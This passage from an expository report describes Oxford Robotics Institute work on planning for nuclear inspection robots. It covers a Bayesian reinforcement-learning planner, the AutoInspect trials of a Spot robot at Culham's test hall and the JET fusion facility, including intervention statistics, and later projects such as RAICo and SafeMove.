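In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Single-Episode Missions in Partially Unknown Environments* (2022), Budd, Duckworth and colleagues developed a faster way to plan with such predictions. They acknowledge a different research grant and neither hub, so the paper is related to the hub work but may not be part of it.

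Reinforcement learning usually involves trial and error over many attempts. A robot on a single mission has only one attempt, so it should explore only when the information is likely to be worth the effort of gathering it. Suppose a vehicle can choose between a route that always takes 60 minutes and a second route that takes 40 minutes if the current helps and 90 if it does not, with equal chances. The second averages 65 minutes, so a planner that compares averages will choose the first. But if the vehicle can measure the current five minutes along the second route, it can turn back if the current is unhelpful, take the first route instead, and finish in 70 minutes. The average is then (0.5 × 40) + (0.5 × 70) = 55 minutes, so starting on the second route is the better choice.

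To find plans like this, the planner has to account for readings the vehicle has not yet taken. It does so by making the state include everything the vehicle has done and measured so far. This makes the number of states enormous, so the planner simulates many possible journeys and concentrates on the most promising.

Earlier methods updated the Gaussian process after every simulated reading, which is slow. The group's planner instead draws a new, complete map of possible currents at the start of each simulated journey and treats it as true until that journey ends. The real vehicle will not have a map, so the planner chooses each simulated move using only what the vehicle would have measured by then. The group proved that this shortcut produces every sequence of moves and readings with the same probability as the slower method. With it, the planner simulated about 40 times as many journeys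 per second as one rival and 100 times as many as another.

The group tested the planner on simulated crossings of a 10 km square of sea, with currents taken from real data. With one second of computing per move, its crossing times were close to the shortest possible for a vehicle that knew the currents in advance. It also outperformed both rivals in a simulated reactor room, where the robot had to reach a goal with as little total radiation exposure as possible. But with three seconds of planning per move, the robot spent about half the mission standing still in the radiation, and its exposure went up. A later method by Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, which the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Publications @ GOALS* lists under 2026, learns how long to plan before each move. In Budd's tests it did better than any fixed planning time.

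The 2022 planner has not had a field trial like the one in Loch Ness. It assumes that readings contain almost no noise, and the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of readings and prediction locations. It also minimises expected exposure without setting a limit on it, so it may send a robot briefly through a very radioactive spot if that keeps total exposure down. SafeEstMDP, the group's method for exploring nuclear sites, would rule that route out.

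## From research to routine inspection: AutoInspect at Culham

At Corsham and Loch Ness, the group's planners ran for one short mission at a time. The operator of a nuclear site needs a robot that makes the same round every day for weeks and rarely needs help. The group's system for this is AutoInspect, which Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues describe in *AutoInspect* (2024) and, with more data, in a longer *AutoInspect* paper. They tested it at Culham in Oxfordshire, first in a robotics test hall and then beside a fusion reactor. Hawes is the last author of both papers and the corresponding author of the longer one.

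Both papers credit Innovate UK, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) and the European consortium EUROfusion, but neither hub. One of Hawes's slides has the heading "RAIN Expansion + Innovate UK". The connection is firmer on the Oxford Robotics Institute's project page, *AutoInspect*, which lists ORCA, RAIN and an Innovate UK project with the company Createc as funders of the projects that developed the system. Hub money therefore seems to have paid for some of the early work, and other grants for the long trials.

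### How AutoInspect works

An operator first drives the robot round the site by remote control while a laser scanner builds a 3D map. The software records the robot's position about every metre and turns the positions into a graph, with places as nodes and the stretches the robot can travel between them as edges. Staff then remove surplus nodes, adjust the rest, and add the inspection points and the charging dock. Setup usually takes less than an hour from arrival on site to the first autonomous run.

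The robot at Culham was a Spot, which avoids obstacles by itself and can dock to recharge. A 1.5 kg box on its back held the scanner, three cameras and the computer that ran AutoInspect. Maurice Fallon's group at the Oxford institute provided the mapping, and Hawes's group provided the mission planning.

A task is an action at a node, such as taking a photograph or measuring gamma radiation for a minute, and a mission is a list of tasks. If the order of the tasks does not matter, the software looks for a short tour of their nodes, which is the travelling salesperson problem. A scheduler starts each mission at a set time, but a battery monitor can override it. When the charge is low, the monitor blocks every mission, including any that a person requests, and sends the robot to the nearest dock.

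Between tasks, the robot takes the path through the graph that minimises distance, time or another measure. If it cannot get along an edge, AutoInspect temporarily closes that edge and finds the best path without it. In one simulated mission, an obstacle blocked the passage between two nodes, and the robot's own navigation planned a very long detour to the second node. AutoInspect detected that the detour was much longer than the edge should have been, abandoned the edge and planned a new route.

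This is simpler than planning with an MDP, because AutoInspect does not use probabilities. In the earlier example, it would always try the short corridor first, however often it was blocked, unless someone changed the values AutoInspect uses to compare routes.

### Seven weeks in a test hall, five beside a reactor

Early versions had run for a few hours at a time. The institute's project page lists runs in spring 2022 at a Chevron plant in Ghent and at Calder Hall, Sellafield. It describes the Calder Hall run as the first autonomous robot inspection demonstration at Sellafield, although CARMA had surveyed a floor there in 2019.

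The first long trial, in UKAEA's test hall, was meant to find faults and give staff confidence in the system. The second was in the torus hall of the Joint European Torus (JET), a large fusion machine that had recently closed. The hall was still hazardous after two rounds of experiments with deuterium and tritium, according to UKAEA's *Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance*, and the robot had to avoid the people decommissioning JET. No one had used a fully autonomous mobile robot in a fusion facility before.

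| | Test hall | JET |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 18 July to 5 September 2023 | 21 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Length | 49 days | 35 days |
| Missions | 84 | 81 |
| Missions completed in full | 72 | 70 |
| Inspection actions completed | 673 of 730 (92%) | 571 of 653 (87%) |
| Time spent on missions | 13 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Distance walked | 13.6 km | 15 km |
| Minor interventions | 12 | 10 |
| Serious interventions | 9 | 1 |
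| Fatal interventions | 4 | 5 |

The lower completion rate at JET is misleading. Four of the eight failed missions there fell on a weekend when staff had deliberately disabled the robot's movement but left the schedule running. Excluding those four missions, the rate would be about 93 per cent, much the same as in the test hall. The eight failed missions lost 72 actions in total, an average of nine each.

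The robot's thermal images showed a reactor component cooling over 24 hours. The robot also photographed one electronics board 60 times from about five metres away. The pictures differed in position by an average of 3 per cent of their width and 5 per cent of their height, so an operator could compare them from one day to the next.

### How often people had to step in

Staniaszek and colleagues count as an *intervention* any change a person makes to the system's state, and they sort interventions into three classes:

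- *Minor* interventions are ordinary use, such as editing the map or adding a mission, and faults that do not affect what the system can do.
- *Serious* interventions are those in which someone changes or restarts part of the system while it is running.
- *Fatal* interventions are restarts of all the software or of the hardware. The word refers to the run and not to the robot.

In the test hall, the serious ones included telling the robot where it was (three times) and restarting its navigation (three times).

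The usual summary is the mean time between interventions, excluding minor ones. At JET there were six non-minor interventions in 35 days, a mean of 140 hours (840 ÷ 6). The papers give 78 hours for the test hall, but their count of 13 interventions in 49 days gives about 90 hours (1,176 ÷ 13). A figure of 78 would fit 15 interventions. The longer paper describes the interval at JET as almost twice as long as in the test hall, but on the corrected figure it was about 55 per cent longer.

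Even that could be luck, because there were so few interventions. If the true intervention rate had been the same in both places and the interventions had been independent, the result at JET would have been at least this good about one time in four. But the interventions tended to cluster, which weakens the comparison further. Better evidence of progress is that the team found and fixed specific faults between the trials, and that the core mapping and navigation software caused none of the interventions at JET.

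The 140 hours are also mostly hours in which the robot sat on its dock. It spent about 1 per cent of the first trial on missions and 2 per cent of the second. Counting only that time, people intervened once for every hour of work in the test hall and once for every 3.25 hours at JET. (The average mission lengths in the papers imply rather more working time, which would raise these figures to about 1.2 and 4.5 hours.)

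An operator needs both measures. The first shows how often someone has to be available, which is about once every six days if the robot runs two short missions a day, as at JET. The second helps show how much more help the robot might need if it worked longer hours. A robot that spent eight hours a day on missions could need help two or three times a day if faults come from the work, but the extra work would make no difference if they come from simply being switched on.

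One fault in the test hall appeared only after a long run, when the computer overheated and slowed down, and the robot lost track of its position. At JET, all five fatal interventions happened because a monitoring program sometimes shut everything down when an operator reconnected. The team suspects that this program also caused three of the four in the test hall. Building work at JET kept changing the schedule, so operators reconnected more often there. The number of failures therefore depended on how often people checked on the robot, and neither measure accounts for this.

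The longest runs without a serious or fatal intervention were 14 days in the test hall and 15 at JET. Hawes's earlier STRANDS project had once kept a robot running for 28 days, but in gentler surroundings such as offices and a care home, so the advance at Culham was operating in a harsher environment.

### A record of reliability and a guarantee

The Culham figures count actual outcomes, including faults that no one would have put in the model behind a probabilistic guarantee. An MDP of the torus hall might include the chance of a blocked passage, but probably not a monitoring program that shuts down the robot's software or a disk that fills up with log files, as one did in the test hall. Either fault could stop a robot from finishing its round, even if its policy had a 99 per cent guarantee of doing so.

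Simulation also misses such faults. A simulated wheeled robot running AutoInspect completed all 120 missions and travelled 2,124 edges without a failure. When the team first put a new version of the software on a real robot of the same type, 5 of 19 missions failed because of problems with the navigation controllers. The team fixed these problems, and the next 20 missions all succeeded.

The record applies only to two buildings, a light schedule and software that has since changed, and it cannot be used to estimate the chance of completing a mission no one has tried. It also measures whether the robot kept working, not whether it followed a safety rule. A robot could go months without an intervention while regularly walking through areas that were too radioactive.

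AutoInspect records the time and result of every attempt to travel an edge. Staniaszek and colleagues plan to learn success probabilities from these data, use those probabilities to compute policies, and tell operators how likely each mission is to succeed.

The data from the test hall show one difficulty. The robot made 4,565 attempts to travel an edge, and 374 failed. Automatic retries dealt with most of these, leaving 31 journeys along an edge that never succeeded, out of about 4,220. That is a failure rate of 0.7 per cent. A mission involved about 50 such journeys, so if failures were independent, the chance of a mission without one would be

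0.993⁵⁰ ≈ 0.70

and the system would warn its operator that three missions in ten would run into trouble. In fact only 12 of the 84 missions, or 14 per cent, fell short for any reason. Some of the difference may be due to successful rerouting, but most of the failures also occurred on days when something larger had gone wrong. A model built from average rates would be too gloomy on ordinary days and too optimistic on bad ones. To do better, it would need a state for the health of the robot's own software.

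### Planning when tasks take an unknown time

Tasks vary in how long they take as well as in whether they succeed. In *Time-bounded planning with uncertain task duration distributions* (2025), Staniaszek, Brudermüller and colleagues, including Hawes and Lacerda, consider a robot that has a fixed time to do as much useful work as possible at many locations. The robot can predict how difficult each task will be but cannot know this for certain in advance.

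In an invented example, a robot has 12 minutes for three inspections, ignoring walking time. The first is equally likely to take 4 minutes or 10, and the robot can tell which when it gets there. The other two take 5 minutes each. A robot that works down the list completes two inspections if the first is quick and one if it is slow, an average of 1.5. A robot that skips the first inspection when it would be slow always completes two.

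To find such policies, the planner uses an MDP that includes the time in every state, as at Loch Ness. With many locations, the full model is too large to solve. As with the robot teams, each task doubles the number of states, so 20 tasks multiply it by more than a million. The researchers therefore restrict the robot's movements using a travelling salesperson tour. If the order of visits is completely fixed, the planner only has to track how far along the tour the robot is, but the best policy may use a different order.

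Staniaszek and colleagues solved the models with PRISM, a program that computes probabilities and expected rewards for such models. They tested the policies on maps of real buildings, for cleaning and ultraviolet disinfection. According to the abstract in UKAEA's records, titled *Difficulty-Aware Planning for Time-Bounded Mobile Robot Missions*, the policies did better than a set of fixed rules and a planner that ignored difficulty. They also ran the policies on a four-legged robot in an industrial building, with simulated inspection tasks.

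In 2022, Hawes and Fallon advertised a doctoral project on long-term inspection planning in FindAPhD's *Research Studentship in Mission Planning for Long-Term Multi-Objective Remote Inspection*. The project was to look for policies that could guarantee a level of service, such as at least an hour's inspection of every location over a week or a month. The robot would also need spare time for repairs and operators' requests. A guaranteed level of service is closer to what a site manager would ask for than the probability of completing one mission.

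### What Hawes thinks stands in the way

Hawes ended his talk on nuclear inspection with six challenges: keeping in contact with robots, retrieving them when they get stuck, decontaminating them for reuse, getting them to the places that need inspecting, winning operators' confidence, and deciding how much control to leave to a person.

AutoInspect helps most with communication and control. All its software runs on the robot, which needs a network connection only to receive new commands, so it can continue its round if the signal drops. The battery monitor also makes the robot less likely to run out of power far from its dock. But scheduling and rerouting can't retrieve a robot with a broken leg, and decontamination depends on how the robot is built.

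Robert Skilton, head of research at UKAEA's robotics centre, said the JET trial was meant to check the technology's reliability and "instil trust and confidence" in it. Hawes gave a more academic reason, saying that the requirements and constraints of such projects lead his group to invent new algorithms. One example is the plan to learn probabilities from deployment data, which came from running the robot for weeks.

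Hawes has also argued that the measurements may be as valuable as the labour saved. In a June 2024 talk, which Wodecki (2024) reported in *Robots as a Data Source*, he used JET as an example of how autonomous robots can repeat measurements in a way that people would struggle to match. This seems a stronger case for routine inspection than replacing a single human visit, because a person can photograph a component once but is unlikely to return to exactly the same spot twice a day for five weeks.

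### Nuclear robotics after the hubs

Much of the effort to get robots into regular use at Sellafield has moved to the Robotics and AI Collaboration (RAICo), which grew out of RAIN's work there. Its five members, according to UKAEA's *RAICo*, are the University of Manchester, Sellafield Ltd, AWE Nuclear Security Technologies, UKAEA and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority. RAICo's funding for 2022 to 2025 was £28 million, according to UKRI. Its first centre, in Whitehaven, opened in 2023 and houses about 15 researchers. In 2025 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority awarded the contract for a second phase directly to UKAEA.

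RAICo focuses more on handling and cutting up waste and on digital tools than on deciding where robots should go. One of its products is a robotic tool that wipes surfaces to test them for contamination, which Sellafield's staff do hundreds of times a day. *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* describes the tool's first trial there.

Oxford has taken part through Manchester, though it is not one of the five members. Hawes has a more direct role in a separate group of universities that advises Sellafield's robotics centre. He leads Oxford's part in the group, according to the University of Oxford, while Manchester leads the group overall. ACORN's *Our team* also lists him as a principal investigator of a programme to train nuclear robotics workers in Oxfordshire and Cumbria.

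The institute's work with industry has also moved from inspecting waste to transporting it. *SafeMove* (Marquez-Gamez, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) presents a self-driving system for transporting radioactive packages. The engineering company AtkinsRéalis developed it with the Oxford institute. Sites that used to move packages monthly are starting to move them daily, and drivers would be exposed to radiation each time. The system can work on different vehicles, navigates without GPS, and takes risk into account when it changes its route.

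The developers tested SafeMove in places that resembled nuclear sites and carried out a risk assessment based on ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles. Such an assessment identifies what could fail and how badly it could hurt someone, then sets requirements to match. It covers faults in sensors and software that a mission planner's model usually leaves out, and safety engineers already know how to examine this kind of evidence. In the abstract, the developers call the system's reliability exceptional but give no failure rate.

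In April 2026 the Oxford Robotics Institute announced a wider partnership with AtkinsRéalis, which had already built Oxford's systems into robots that navigate, map and find radiation hotspots at Sellafield and at Sizewell A, a closed power station in Suffolk. The partners plan to extend this work to other countries, starting with mobile inspection robots and robot arms.
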